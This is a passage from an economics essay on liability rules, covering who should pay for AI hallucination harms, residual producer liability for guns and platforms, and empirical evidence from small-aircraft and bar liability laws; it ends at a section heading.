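In many professional uses of AI, the user can check the output and the developer can make the system more accurate. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models the choice between holding the professional user liable and holding the developer liable for harm from hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs.

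In the model, the operator chooses between a safe option and a risky one, as a doctor might choose between an established drug and surgery. The safe option is worth nothing and harms nobody. The risky option is worth *V* to the operator, but with probability *q* it does harm *H* to a third party and damage *d* to the operator's reputation.

Before choosing, the operator can buy advice from an AI system. The system is reliable with probability *p*, and its advice is then correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. The operator can spend *k* on a check that catches a hallucination with probability *m*. The developer can spend money to raise *p* above a publicly known baseline, but buyers can't see whether it has done so.

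Most of the analysis deals with options that are too dangerous to choose without good advice. A liable operator bears all the consequences, so for any given level of accuracy, they check when they should and make the right choice. But the developer then spends nothing on accuracy, because it owes no damages and, as with the hidden $25 redesign, buyers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see.

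A liable developer that expects no checking will improve accuracy until the marginal cost reaches *qH*/2. If it expects the operator to check, it will stop when the marginal cost reaches (1 − *m*)*qH*/2, because the checks will catch most hallucinations before they do damage. So developers may make less accurate systems when operators get better at checking. Operators who can make the developer pay for the harm often have less reason to check, although they may still do so to protect their reputation.

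De Chiara and colleagues find that holding the operator liable can be better only if it gets the operator to check, checking is worthwhile, and the AI's baseline accuracy is in a middle range. If the AI is very unreliable, nobody will use it for dangerous decisions, whoever is liable. If it is very reliable, even a liable operator won't check, so making the operator liable gives up the developer's investment and gains nothing.

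For their illustration, they set *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2, along with a formula for the cost of improving accuracy. Putting these numbers through the model gives the following net benefits, in the same units as *V*:

| Baseline reliability | Operator liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 65% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 80% | 2.04 | 2.19 |
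| 90% | 2.36 | 2.60 |

With these numbers, a liable operator checks favourable advice when the baseline is between about 14% and 89%. But developer liability becomes the better rule at about 65%, while the operator would still be checking, because a check can only remove bad advice. A doctor who catches a hallucination falls back on the drug, even though surgery would have worked 70% of the time. A more accurate system would have given the doctor good advice.

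As the technology improves, the best rule can change from operator liability to developer liability. Even then, the developer of a better product would probably owe less in total, since there would be fewer accidents to pay for.

The result depends on buyers not being able to see how accurate the product is. If they could, holding the operator liable would lead to both the right investment and the right amount of checking. This is a good argument for the disclosure rules and independent testing that Ball wants, because they would remove the main reason in the model for holding developers liable.

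In the model, making the developer liable is always better when the risky option is safe enough to choose without any advice, because the operator then follows favourable advice without checking it, whoever is liable. De Chiara and colleagues also assume that both parties can pay in full, and they note that the best rule would change if either couldn't.

One compromise is to make the operator liable unless they checked the output, in which case the developer is liable. This gives the operator a strong reason to check, sometimes too strong, and leaves fewer situations in which it is best to hold only the operator liable. But a court would have to find out whether the operator checked, and sometimes what they found.

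### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have often dealt with one kind of hallucination, the fabricated legal case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023, a New York lawyer relied on ChatGPT and cited fabricated cases (ten, according to Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases*). Judges have generally held the lawyer responsible for mistakes like this. That fits the model well, because looking up a case takes little effort and is almost certain to expose a fake.

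In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, local counsel, had the least opportunity to check the brief. He said he had received it at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

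Other penalties have threatened lawyers' careers as well as their money. *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that an appeal court that suspected AI use sanctioned a lawyer over fake citations and referred them for possible discipline. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that another judge removed lawyers from a case after learning that both sides had used AI. A lawyer who couldn't pay a large fine may still fear losing their licence, so professional discipline can help deter lawyers without money, as prison does for other people who can't pay.

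It isn't clear how well the sanctions deter lawyers. Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). The sanctions haven't ended the problem, but they may still deter some lawyers. The count probably rose partly because more lawyers were using AI and more people were looking for fakes, and it doesn't include briefs that lawyers checked and corrected before filing.

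Developers could also help by making their tools more accurate. Specialist legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), although newer tools may do better. *Handling Hallucinations* also quotes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The rule puts the duty to check on the user, who can do it in minutes.

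Collecting money from a user can be harder, even when the user is a lawyer. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money themselves.

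## Charging the user first and the producer for the rest

Under residual producer liability, the user pays first and the producer pays only what the user can't. This is a compromise between charging the user and charging the largest producer. Victims can recover everything as long as the producer is solvent, and users with assets to lose still have a reason to be careful.

Hay and Spier published the final version of their analysis of this rule, known as residual liability, in 2005. Their model predicts how safe a product will be, how carefully people will use it and how much of it they will buy. In the simplest version, where all users pose the same risk and have the same wealth, residual liability is the best strict liability rule whenever users can't pay in full. When users differ in risk or wealth, residual liability can be worse than holding only the user liable.

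### The model

Competing manufacturers sell a product that sometimes injures strangers. For each unit, the manufacturer spends *x* on safety features and the user spends *y* on care, in money or effort. The probability of an injury is π(*x*, *y*), which falls by less and less as *x* or *y* rises. An injury does damage *d*, and the user has assets *w*. Buyers can see how safe a product is before they buy it. Hay and Spier set all other production costs to zero to keep the algebra simple.

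Let *P*(*z*) be the value of the *z*th unit to its buyer, leaving liability aside. If people buy *q* units, the net benefit to society is

*S* = ∫₀^*q* [*P*(*z*) − π(*x*, *y*)*d* − *x* − *y*] d*z*

The formula takes each unit's value to the buyer and subtracts the expected harm to strangers, the cost of the safety features and the cost of the user's care. It leaves out damages because they only move money between people, but damages still change what manufacturers and users choose to do.

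Under user liability, the user pays min(*d*, *w*), the smaller of the damage *d* and their assets *w*, and the manufacturer pays nothing. Under residual liability, the user pays the same amount and the manufacturer pays the rest, *d* − min(*d*, *w*). If a user with $100,000 does $1 million of damage, they lose $100,000 under both rules, but under residual liability the manufacturer pays the other $900,000.

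Competition pushes the price down to *x* plus the damages the manufacturer expects to pay. A buyer's total cost per unit is therefore *x* + *y* + π(*x*, *y*) times the combined damages the user and the manufacturer owe. If those damages equal *d*, the buyer faces the product's full cost to society and buys the right amount. Manufacturers compete to keep the buyer's total cost low, so they add any safety feature that prevents more harm than it costs.

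### What the rule fixes and what it doesn't

If users can pay in full, they alone owe *d*. They take the right amount of care, pay extra for worthwhile safety features, and buy the product only when it is worth its full cost. User liability then gives the best possible outcome, and so does residual liability, because the manufacturer has no shortfall to pay.

That result assumes users weigh future costs sensibly. *Liability for Third-Party Harm When Harm-Inflicting Consumers Are Present Biased* (Friehe, Rößler and Dong, 2020) finds a case for moving some of the loss onto the manufacturer when users give too much weight to the present. Such users skimp on safety even if they can afford to pay for an accident.

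When users can't pay in full, user liability leads to unsafe products, careless users and too many sales. Residual liability fixes the unsafe products and the excess sales. In the gun lock example, an owner with $100,000 wouldn't pay $30 for a lock that saved them only $6 in expected damages. Under residual liability, the manufacturer expects to pay $90 per gun without the lock and $36 with it, so it fits the lock. The price rises by $66 and the owner expects to pay another $4 in damages, for a total of $70, which matches the cost to society. Someone who values the gun at only $50 more than it costs to make will no longer buy one.

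Under this rule, the owner may still take too little care. Suppose locking the gun in a cabinet takes $10 worth of trouble and cuts the remaining risk from 4 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. That would prevent $20 of expected harm but save this owner only $2, so they wouldn't do it. An owner with more than $500,000 would. Under the largest-producer rule, no owner, however rich, would have a financial reason to use the cabinet.

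Hay and Spier prove that no other strict liability rule does better than this one when users are equally risky and equally wealthy. A court can't take more than *w* from a user, so charging users *w* makes them as careful as damages can make them. Charging the manufacturer exactly the shortfall then makes the price right. The proof also holds if some people value the product more than others.

The same reasoning applies to users who have money but are unlikely to be taken to court, such as those who misuse a product anonymously. It also applies to deliberate harm. Hay and Spier point out that even criminals can limit the collateral damage they do or look for legal work, and that liability gives owners a reason to keep their guns away from thieves.

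A negligence rule could make users more careful, as it did the contractor in the earlier example. An owner would need only $250,000, instead of $500,000, to find the gun cabinet worthwhile. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022) propose a rule of this kind for robots, under which operators and victims bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence and manufacturers pay for the rest. Unlike Hay and Spier's rule, this protects careful operators. But it divides liability by fault instead of wealth, so if a careless operator had no money, the victim would still need the manufacturer to cover the shortfall.

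### When a few buyers do all the harm

Hay and Spier show how badly residual liability can work, using the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Out of every 100 potential buyers, 99 are harmless and value the product at $12.99. The other values it at $310.01 and does $300 of harm to strangers with it. Each person buys at most one unit, no buyer could pay damages, no precaution would help, and sellers can't tell the harmful buyer from the others.

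By Hay and Spier's measure, everyone should have the product. Each harmless buyer values it at $2.99 more than the $10 it costs to make, and the harmful buyer values it at one cent more than that $10 and the $300 of harm combined.

Under user liability, the price is $10 and all 100 people buy. Total surplus is $296.02, with $296.01 from the 99 harmless buyers and one cent from the harmful one.

Under residual liability, manufacturers expect to pay an average of $3 in damages per unit, so the price rises to $13. That is a cent more than harmless buyers will pay, so all 99 of them leave. Every remaining sale leads to $300 of damages, so the price rises to $310. The harmful buyer still buys, and the total surplus is one cent.

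In this example, residual liability destroys $296.01 of benefit and prevents no harm. It does get the victims their $300, which they would not receive under user liability. But this payment does not raise welfare as Hay and Spier measure it, because they count a dollar the same whoever receives it.

A small change in the numbers would change this result, though. If the harmless buyers valued the product at $13.01, they would all still buy it, the two rules would produce the same surplus, and the victims would be paid.

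The example also leaves out safeguards, which are a large part of the case for charging producers. Suppose a $1 safety feature would halve the harm. Under user liability nobody would pay for it, since nobody expects to pay damages. Under residual liability manufacturers would add it, because the price would be $12.50 ($10 to make the product, $1 for the feature and $1.50 for damages) instead of $13. The harmless buyers would still buy the product, and the surplus would be $346.02, $50 more than under user liability.

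More generally, the result depends on who stops buying when the price rises. A manufacturer that can't tell its customers apart adds the *average* harm per unit to its price. The ideal surcharge is the *marginal* harm, which is the harm per unit done by the buyers a small price rise would drive away. Suppose a harmful group buys *A* units and does harm *a* with each, while a safer group buys *B* units and does harm *b* with each. The average harm is (*aA* + *bB*)/(*A* + *B*). If a small price rise cuts the first group's purchases by *A*′ units and the second group's by *B*′, the marginal harm is (*aA*′ + *bB*′)/(*A*′ + *B*′).

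If 990 buyers are harmless and 10 do $300 of harm each, the average harm is $3 per buyer. Suppose a small price rise drives away 95 harmless buyers and 5 harmful ones. Those 100 buyers would have done an average of $15 of harm each, so a $3 surcharge is too low, but better than none. If the rise instead drives away 100 harmless buyers and no harmful ones, it prevents no harm, and any surcharge is too high. Hay and Spier prove that residual liability is always better than user liability when the harmful group is more sensitive to price. When the harmful group is less sensitive, either rule can be better.

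It isn't obvious which case fits guns. In a 2003 draft, Hay and Spier suppose that criminals will pay more for a gun than law-abiding people will, but they give no evidence for this. Somebody planning a massacre probably doesn't care much about an extra $70, but a teenager with little money might. They also note that higher prices could restrain some people whom no threat of punishment deters, because those people couldn't afford the product.

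The concentration of harm also matters. If the $3 average came from 100 buyers who each did $3 of harm, a buyer who valued the product at $12.99 shouldn't have it, because it would cost society $13. Residual liability would deter that buyer, which is the right result. User liability looks better as more of the same total harm comes from a few people who don't care about the price.

This complicates Erdil's case for charging producers when a few people could do enormous harm with their products. In the earlier example, one person out of a million users did all the damage. But the surcharge was about $20 a year, so it would drive away only those harmless users who gain less than that from the product. The loss is serious only when the surcharge is large compared with what ordinary users gain.

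If sellers could identify the harmful buyer, they would charge that person $310 and everyone else $10, which would solve the problem. If they can't, a court could award less than the full shortfall. Damages of $297 instead of $300 would keep the price at $12.97, and all 100 buyers would stay in the market. But a court would have to know a lot about demand to choose the right figure, and lower damages weaken the manufacturer's incentive to make the product safer.

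### Solvent buyers who pay twice

Residual liability also works poorly when some buyers can pay for the harm they do and others can't. In an example from the 2003 draft, a product costs nothing to make and has a one-in-three chance of doing $12 of damage, so each use costs society $4 on average. Half the buyers can pay in full and the other half have nothing.

If both groups buy under residual liability, the manufacturer covers half of the accidents and charges $2. A solvent buyer pays that $2 and also expects to pay $4 in damages. Solvent people who value the product at between $4 and $6 should buy it, but they won't. Under user liability they would buy it, but so would insolvent people who value it at only a few cents.

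Manufacturers will compete for solvent buyers, who are cheaper to serve. A manufacturer can attract them by offering a safer product at a price that appeals only to people who worry about paying damages. In Hay and Spier's model, solvent people therefore buy products that are too safe.

Suppose some gun buyers could pay the full $1 million and others own nothing. A gun with the $30 lock leaves $40 of expected damage, so insolvent buyers pay $70 more than they would for a basic gun, $30 for the lock and $40 for the damage. Manufacturers would like to sell the same gun to solvent buyers for only $30 extra, but insolvent buyers would buy it too. To prevent this, manufacturers must also charge $70 extra for the solvent buyers' gun and spend the other $40 on more safety features.

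If those features cut the risk from 4 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, they cost $40 and prevent $10 of expected harm. The solvent buyer pays $70 for the gun and expects to pay $30 in damages, for a total of $100. That is still less than the $110 total for the other gun, which also sells for $70 but carries $40 in expected damages. Under user liability, the buyer's total would have been only $70.

So residual liability wastes $30 on each solvent buyer but saves $30 on each insolvent buyer, who would otherwise have bought a gun without a lock. If the number of guns sold stays the same, residual liability is better only when more than half of the buyers are insolvent. Hay and Spier prove that such a cutoff exists in general. They also find that the market may never settle when few buyers are insolvent, because each set of products gives some manufacturer an opportunity to offer a different one.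 Economists know the same problem from insurance markets.

This seems less worrying than the problem of harmful buyers. A solvent customer could prove that they can pay by showing the seller an insurance certificate, which is much cheaper than buying unnecessary safety features. For products that could do millions of dollars of damage, very few individuals would be solvent anyway.

### Taxes and compulsory insurance

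A tax could replace the producer's liability. Hay and Spier would set it equal to the marginal harm, which would avoid the $13 price that drove out the harmless buyers. The tax would also save the cost of many lawsuits. But the government would have to work out the right tax for each market, and a fixed tax doesn't reward better design. If every gun carries a $90 tax whether or not it has a lock, the manufacturer has no reason to fit one.

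The government could require locks directly, or make manufacturers liable if their safety features fall below an acceptable standard. Hay and Spier think liability has an advantage over both options, because manufacturers probably know more than regulators about how to improve their products.

Compulsory insurance for users has some of the same problems as residual liability. An insurer that can't identify dangerous customers charges everyone for the average harm, which drives out harmless people. Hay and Spier add that manufacturers would have too little reason to make safer products. That seems too pessimistic when the insurer knows which model it is covering. If it charged $40 to insure a gun with a lock and $100 to insure one without, a buyer would pay $30 for the lock to save $60 on insurance.

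For an owner with $100,000, the gun lock example gives these results:

| Rule | Does the gun have a lock? | Added cost of owning it | Expected harm to strangers | Owner's own loss in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User liability | No | $10 | $100 | $100,000 |
| Residual liability | Yes | $70 | $40 | $100,000 |
| Producer liable for everything | Yes | $70 | $40 | None |
| User liability and a fixed $90 tax | No | $100 | $100 | $100,000 |
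| Compulsory insurance, same premium for all guns | No | $100 | $100 | None |
| Compulsory insurance, premium depends on the gun | Yes | $70 | $40 | None |

Insurance that distinguishes between guns does nearly as well as residual liability. Hay and Spier observe that manufacturer liability is in effect an insurance policy sold with the product. The main differences are that full insurance leaves owners with no financial stake, unless the insurer makes them pay part of each claim, and that some owners will illegally go without insurance.

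### Producers with market power

Perfect competition is a strong assumption, especially for new technologies with only a few suppliers. A monopolist already charges more than its costs and sells too little, so adding damages to its price can make the shortage worse.

*Probing the case for manufacturer liability for harms caused by judgment-proof consumers* (Friehe, Rössler and Schulte, 2023) compares residual liability with user liability when the producer is a monopolist. Residual liability does better if the firm can see each customer's risk and wealth. It does at least as well if customers differ only in wealth, so the difficulty with solvent buyers in Hay and Spier's competitive market doesn't arise here.

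User liability can be the better rule if customers differ in how much damage they do and the monopolist can't tell them apart. Suppose the firm sells one model to everyone and each customer has $1,000. An accident does $200 of damage if the customer is among the safer 90%, and $5,000 if they are among the other 10%. The average accident does $680 of damage, so preventing one is worth that much to society.

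A monopolist that wants to sell to everybody has to set a price acceptable to its most reluctant customers, who would lose all of their $1,000 in an accident. Under user liability, the firm therefore designs the product as if preventing an accident were worth $1,000, which is already too much. Residual liability raises that figure to $1,400 by adding the average shortfall of $400, so the product becomes even more excessively safe.

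The comparison changes if the riskier customers do $50,000 of damage instead of $5,000. Preventing an accident is then worth $5,180 on average. The monopolist acts as if it were worth $1,000 under user liability and $5,900 under residual liability, so residual liability comes much closer to the true value. In this part of Friehe and colleagues' model, user liability is certain to be the better rule only if customers own at least as much as the average damage and the firm would serve everyone under both rules. Customers are unlikely to own that much when a product could kill many people.

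### Legal costs and juries

Hay and Spier assume that victims are compensated automatically. But pursuing a second defendant costs money, so they would charge the manufacturer only when the user's shortfall is big enough to justify the expense. If a lawnmower does $2,000 of damage and its owner can pay $1,500, a second lawsuit over the remaining $500 would probably cost more than it recovered. Legal costs are a much weaker objection to suing the manufacturer when a user with $50,000 does $20 million of damage.

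They also worry that sympathetic juries could award very large sums and discourage useful business. Juries may not punish companies simply for being rich, however. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors and AI, cites research by Hans that found no support for that idea. Awards could still be too high for other reasons.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for businesses could raise the cost of insuring against injury and end up hurting the people it is supposed to protect. Hay and Spier's model omits this effect because it treats a dollar of damages as costing exactly a dollar.

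### More than one producer

In the model, only one manufacturer can be charged for each injury. Hay and Spier acknowledge that many harms involve several products, as the Oklahoma City bombing did, and leave open where corporate responsibility should end.

The answer probably depends on whether the producers trade with each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, and assumes that only those firms bear the cost of accidents. In this model, the firms are willing to pay the supplier for extra safety training because it reduces that cost. Liability for one firm can therefore lead another firm in the same product chain to make its product safer.

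Suppliers of separate products have no such connection. Suppose a shooter used a gun, ammunition and a rented van, and the court divides the $900,000 shortfall equally between the three suppliers. The $30 gun lock saves the gun manufacturer only $18 in expected damages and the owner $6, so it isn't worth fitting for them. The ammunition manufacturer and the van company would save $36 between them, but to contribute to the lock they would have to make a deal with a gun manufacturer they may never have worked with. Charging the gun manufacturer for the whole shortfall would avoid this problem, but it would leave the other two with no reason to take precautions.

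In AI, the knowledge needed to prevent harm is also often split between parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain from the developer that trains a model, through the deployer that adapts it, to the user. Users know best what they will do with the system, but may not know about weaknesses that the developer or deployer has found. A court that picks one producer to pay the shortfall may therefore pick one that lacks part of the relevant information.

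### Producers that can watch their users

Hay and Spier assume that a manufacturer loses control of its product once it sells it. That is true of a rifle, but a developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and change the model after customers have started using it. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, finds that frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the mechanisms that control their models.

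*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) studies a producer that does have this kind of control, an online platform that businesses pay to reach the public. Some of the businesses are harmful and can't pay for the damage they do. The platform can raise its fee to deter them, or spend money on finding and blocking them. The analysis is the same if the victims are bystanders, so it also fits an AI developer and its customers fairly well.

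Suppose a provider charges $20 a month for a service, which is exactly what it is worth to harmless customers. A few harmful customers value it at $40 a month. Each of them has $5,000 in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of doing $100,000 of damage, which is an expected harm of $100 a month each. Raising the fee would drive out the harmless customers first. The harmful customers would leave first only if they had more than $20,000 to lose, because their expected damages would then make the service worth less to them than to the harmless customers.

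The provider therefore has to find and block the harmful customers. With no liability it won't try, because each of them brings in $20 a month. Under full residual liability, it expects to pay $95 a month for each harmful customer, so blocking one saves it $75 after the lost fee. Being able to block individual customers is a large improvement on the options of Hay and Spier's manufacturer, which could only change the design or the price.

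Hua and Spier find that full residual liability can be excessive here. Blocking a harmful customer prevents $100 of harm and removes $40 of value to that customer, so it is worth $60 to society, but the provider would spend up to $75 to do it. Making the provider pay $80,000 per injury instead of $95,000 would lower that limit to $60.

However, the $15 difference is what the harmful customer gains from the service after paying the fee and their own expected damages. If the customer is running a careless business, there is a case for counting that gain. If they are planning a murder, most people would not count it, and the provider should then pay the full shortfall. Hay and Spier had already noted that it is debatable how to count a criminal's benefit.

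In practice, the provider also makes mistakes when screening. If it sometimes blocks harmless customers, it loses their fees and has less reason to screen. Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability is then at least as high as it would be without these mistakes. Competition between platforms can lower that level.

Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, is less optimistic about charging platforms, because in that model it leads sellers to invest less in safety. This is compatible with Hua and Spier's result because the two models divide liability differently. Zennyo's platform shares liability with its sellers, so increasing its share reduces theirs. In Hua and Spier's model, the platform pays on top of what the harmful businesses already owe. This difference is a good reason to charge the user first, even when the producer is rich and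 has plenty of control.

A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up most of this control, since anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer decides what to train the model to do and whether to release it, but after release it is in much the same position as Hay and Spier's gun manufacturer. If it gives the model away, it also has no price to which it could add the expected damages.

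## How users and sellers behave when liability moves between them

Supporters of user liability assume that people grow careless when somebody else pays for accidents, while supporters of seller liability assume that a seller with money at stake can keep its product away from dangerous buyers. Researchers have tested the first assumption on pilots of small aircraft and the second on bars and gun shops.

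### Pilots who lost the right to sue

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. It is hard to measure because makers and users usually adjust at the same time. If the law moved the cost of crashes from carmakers to drivers, drivers might slow down but carmakers might spend less on brakes, and accident figures would measure only the net effect.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act, a 1994 American law, made it possible to separate users' response to liability from manufacturers'. It ended manufacturers' product liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. Nobody could redesign a plane built in 1975, so any drop in accidents almost had to come from the people who flew and maintained it. Manufacturers could have stopped sending out safety notices, but that would have made accidents more common. *Product Liability and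 Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the cutoff to estimate how pilots and owners responded.

In their model, an accident costs *L*, and the manufacturer bears a share *s* of that loss. A precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by Δ saves Δ*L* in total but saves the user only (1 − *s*)Δ*L*. Say a crash costs $1 million and an extra inspection cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000. The inspection is worth $10, but a pilot who could recover 80% of the loss from the manufacturer gains only $2 from it. The manufacturer, in turn, gets only the share *s* of the benefit of a safer design, so no way of splitting the loss gives both of them the full incentive.

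The comparison group was planes whose manufacturers could still be liable, meaning planes of every age before 1994 and planes under 18 after it. In their 2008 working paper, Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 aircraft from the federal registry and followed them from 1982 to 2003. They controlled for each plane's model, the year it was built, the calendar year and the gradual effects of ageing. They checked whether accidents among planes over 18 fell after 1994 by more than these factors would predict.

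In the preferred estimate, ending manufacturers' liability cut a plane's yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of roughly 7 in 1,000. Tabarrok's own summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), gives the published figure as 13.6%.

Several checks in the working paper support the result. Data from after 1994 alone showed a fall of 11.55% as planes turned 18. A test that dated the law to 1987 showed no fall. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old planes with 19-year-old ones showed a fall of about 15%, but the estimate was too noisy to rule out chance.

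Pilots and owners seem to have flown less and more cautiously. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds, though it had made up only 13% of flying hours before. Total hours probably fell too, but that result wasn't statistically significant. The survey behind these figures covers only two years after the law changed.

It was harder to tell whether pilots took more precautions, because the records covered only planes that had been in accidents, and careful pilots have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, reasoning that a sudden storm hits careful and careless pilots alike. Among these accidents, pilots who could no longer sue were more likely to have worn seatbelts and filed a flight plan, and yearly inspections were 14.5% more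 common.

When Helland and Tabarrok split accidents by severity, they found a fall only in minor ones, which were just 12% of the total. They detected no fall in accidents that destroyed or badly damaged the plane. That makes some sense, since pilots already had strong reasons to avoid a serious crash. But it is hard to reconcile with their estimate that the law prevented about 58 deaths a year, which assumes that deaths fell in proportion to accidents. They put little weight on the split, which implies that minor accidents almost disappeared. If the split is even roughly right, though, the law saved far fewer than 58 lives a year.

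Manufacturers made more new planes after the law passed, and some owners may also have flown their old planes less because they bought new ones. This could explain part of the fall in use, but it wouldn't easily explain why accidents dropped as planes passed 18 years of age.

This is good evidence that users respond to who pays, even when their own lives are at stake. If ending the manufacturer's liability cuts accidents by 11% to 14%, a manufacturer that stays liable has to prevent at least roughly that share through better design to make up for its customers' carelessness. The gun lock, which cut accidents by 60%, would easily prevent enough, but a warning label probably wouldn't.

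Producer liability also affected which planes people flew. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose 775% between 1976 and 1986, and that this cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%. People kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. These changes in which planes people flew can raise the accident rate even if no one is careless, and they may have mattered more than carelessness did.

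### From pilots to strangers

The pilots and owners lost compensation for their own losses, whereas the dispute over guns and AI is mostly about injuries to strangers. It isn't clear whether carelessness is a bigger problem when the victims are strangers. An owner who leaves a pistol in an unlocked car risks much less than a pilot who skips an inspection, so the threat of damages may be one of the few reasons the owner has to be careful. But moving liability to the manufacturer wouldn't change much for an owner who couldn't pay damages anyway. Helland and Tabarrok doubt that their result applies everywhere, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of safety information.

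Studies of drinking provide some evidence about harm to strangers. Sloan, Reilly and Schenzler (1995) used surveys of drinkers from 1984 to 1990 and found that binge drinking episodes were more frequent in states where no-fault car insurance laws barred crash victims from suing the driver. Stout, Sloan and colleagues (2000) found that heavy drinking and drink-driving were both more likely where adult drinkers could sue the bar for their own injuries. Both findings are taken from an evidence table in The Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption*, part of an American public-health project.

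These comparisons are weaker evidence than the aircraft study because states differ in many ways besides their liability laws. But their results agree with the study's, and together they are a serious objection to making the largest producer pay for everything. They are a much weaker objection to residual liability, under which the user still pays first.

### Bars and their customers

Under dram shop laws in most American states, a bar can be liable if it serves someone who is underage or obviously drunk and that person goes on to injure somebody. The drinker is still liable too, so these laws are a fairly good test of what happens when the law holds a seller liable as well as the user.

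Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues (2011) reviewed 11 studies of laws that make bars liable for harm done by customers they overserve, in *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives*. All six studies that measured alcohol-related road deaths found fewer where bars were liable. The reductions ranged from 3.7% to 11.3%, with a median of 6.4%. With about 13,000 such deaths a year in the United States, 6.4% is roughly 830 people.

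Most of these studies compared states with and without the laws during the 1980s and early 1990s. They used much of the same data, so six studies finding the same thing is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. States that made bars liable may also have been turning against drink-driving in other ways. The studies controlled for other alcohol policies, but changes in attitudes are harder to measure.

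Texas offers a cleaner test because the change came from victims' families instead of politicians. In 1983 and 1984, families of people killed in drink-driving crashes filed two well-publicised lawsuits against bars. Single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, fell by about 6.5% after the first lawsuit and by another 5.3% after the second, with the other 47 contiguous states as the comparison group. According to the Community Guide, part of the effect faded with the publicity, but part of it lasted.

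People don't seem to have drunk much less. The two studies that looked at binge drinking found only small decreases, which could easily have been due to chance. The study by Stout and colleagues found that the laws reduced drink-driving without reducing heavy drinking. Perhaps bars that face liability are better at getting drunk customers into a taxi than at refusing to serve them.

In 1996, Sloan, Liang and colleagues surveyed the owners or managers of 778 bars in 48 states for *Liability, Risk Perceptions, and Precautions at Bars* (2000). They asked what precautions each bar took and how likely it was to be sued, or cited by the police or a regulator, if it served drunk or underage customers. Respondents rated the likelihood from 1 ("not at all likely") to 5 ("very likely").

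Bar managers in states with strict liability laws were more worried about lawsuits, and the more worried managers took more precautions. For each additional point of worry on a five-point scale, a bar was about 5 percentage points more likely to give its staff written rules on serving, 4 points more likely to check the references of new staff, and 2 points more likely to ban drinking on the job. Fear of a police citation had no such effect.

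Nervous managers may both expect lawsuits and take more precautions, so the link between the two may have little to do with the law. Sloan and colleagues tried to allow for this by measuring how worried each manager was about unrelated trouble, such as a citation for overcrowding, and most of the results held. Fear of the police did not go with more precautions, as it should have if general nervousness were the explanation. Still, managers were describing their own good behaviour at a single point in time, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on road deaths.

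Liability seems to have changed how bars trained and managed their staff more than whom they let in. Managers who feared lawsuits were slightly more likely to assign someone to watch for underage drinking. But Sloan and colleagues found no clear link between fear of lawsuits and having someone check identification at the door or searching customers for hidden alcohol.

Insurance could weaken the incentive, since an insured bar doesn't pay the damages itself. Rammohan and colleagues found no evidence either way. In the survey, bars whose insurers gave discounts for staff training had more thorough training and were more likely to have written rules. Erdil and Wentworth would expect this, because both rely on insurers to pass the incentive on. Bars with good training may also have looked for insurers that would reward it.

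Police enforcement has been studied less than liability. Rammohan and colleagues found only two studies of crackdowns on serving drunk customers, and the results conflict. In a Michigan county, bars became less likely to serve actors who pretended to be drunk. In Washington State they became much more likely to serve them, although arrests of drunk drivers who had come from those bars fell by about 31%.

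The research on bars therefore supports making a seller liable when it deals with the customer in person, but it doesn't specifically support making the largest producer liable. The largest firm involved is usually a brewer or distiller, which never sees the drinker, and only 5% of the bars in the survey belonged to a chain. Bar liability laws are also much narrower than strict liability. A bar that serves two beers to a sober adult generally owes nothing if he later crashes, whereas Erdil's gun shop would pay for every shooting with a gun it had sold. Many of the studies also predate the late 1990s, when states began to cap damages and require stronger proof, so the laws may have less effect now.

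### Gun dealers in Chicago

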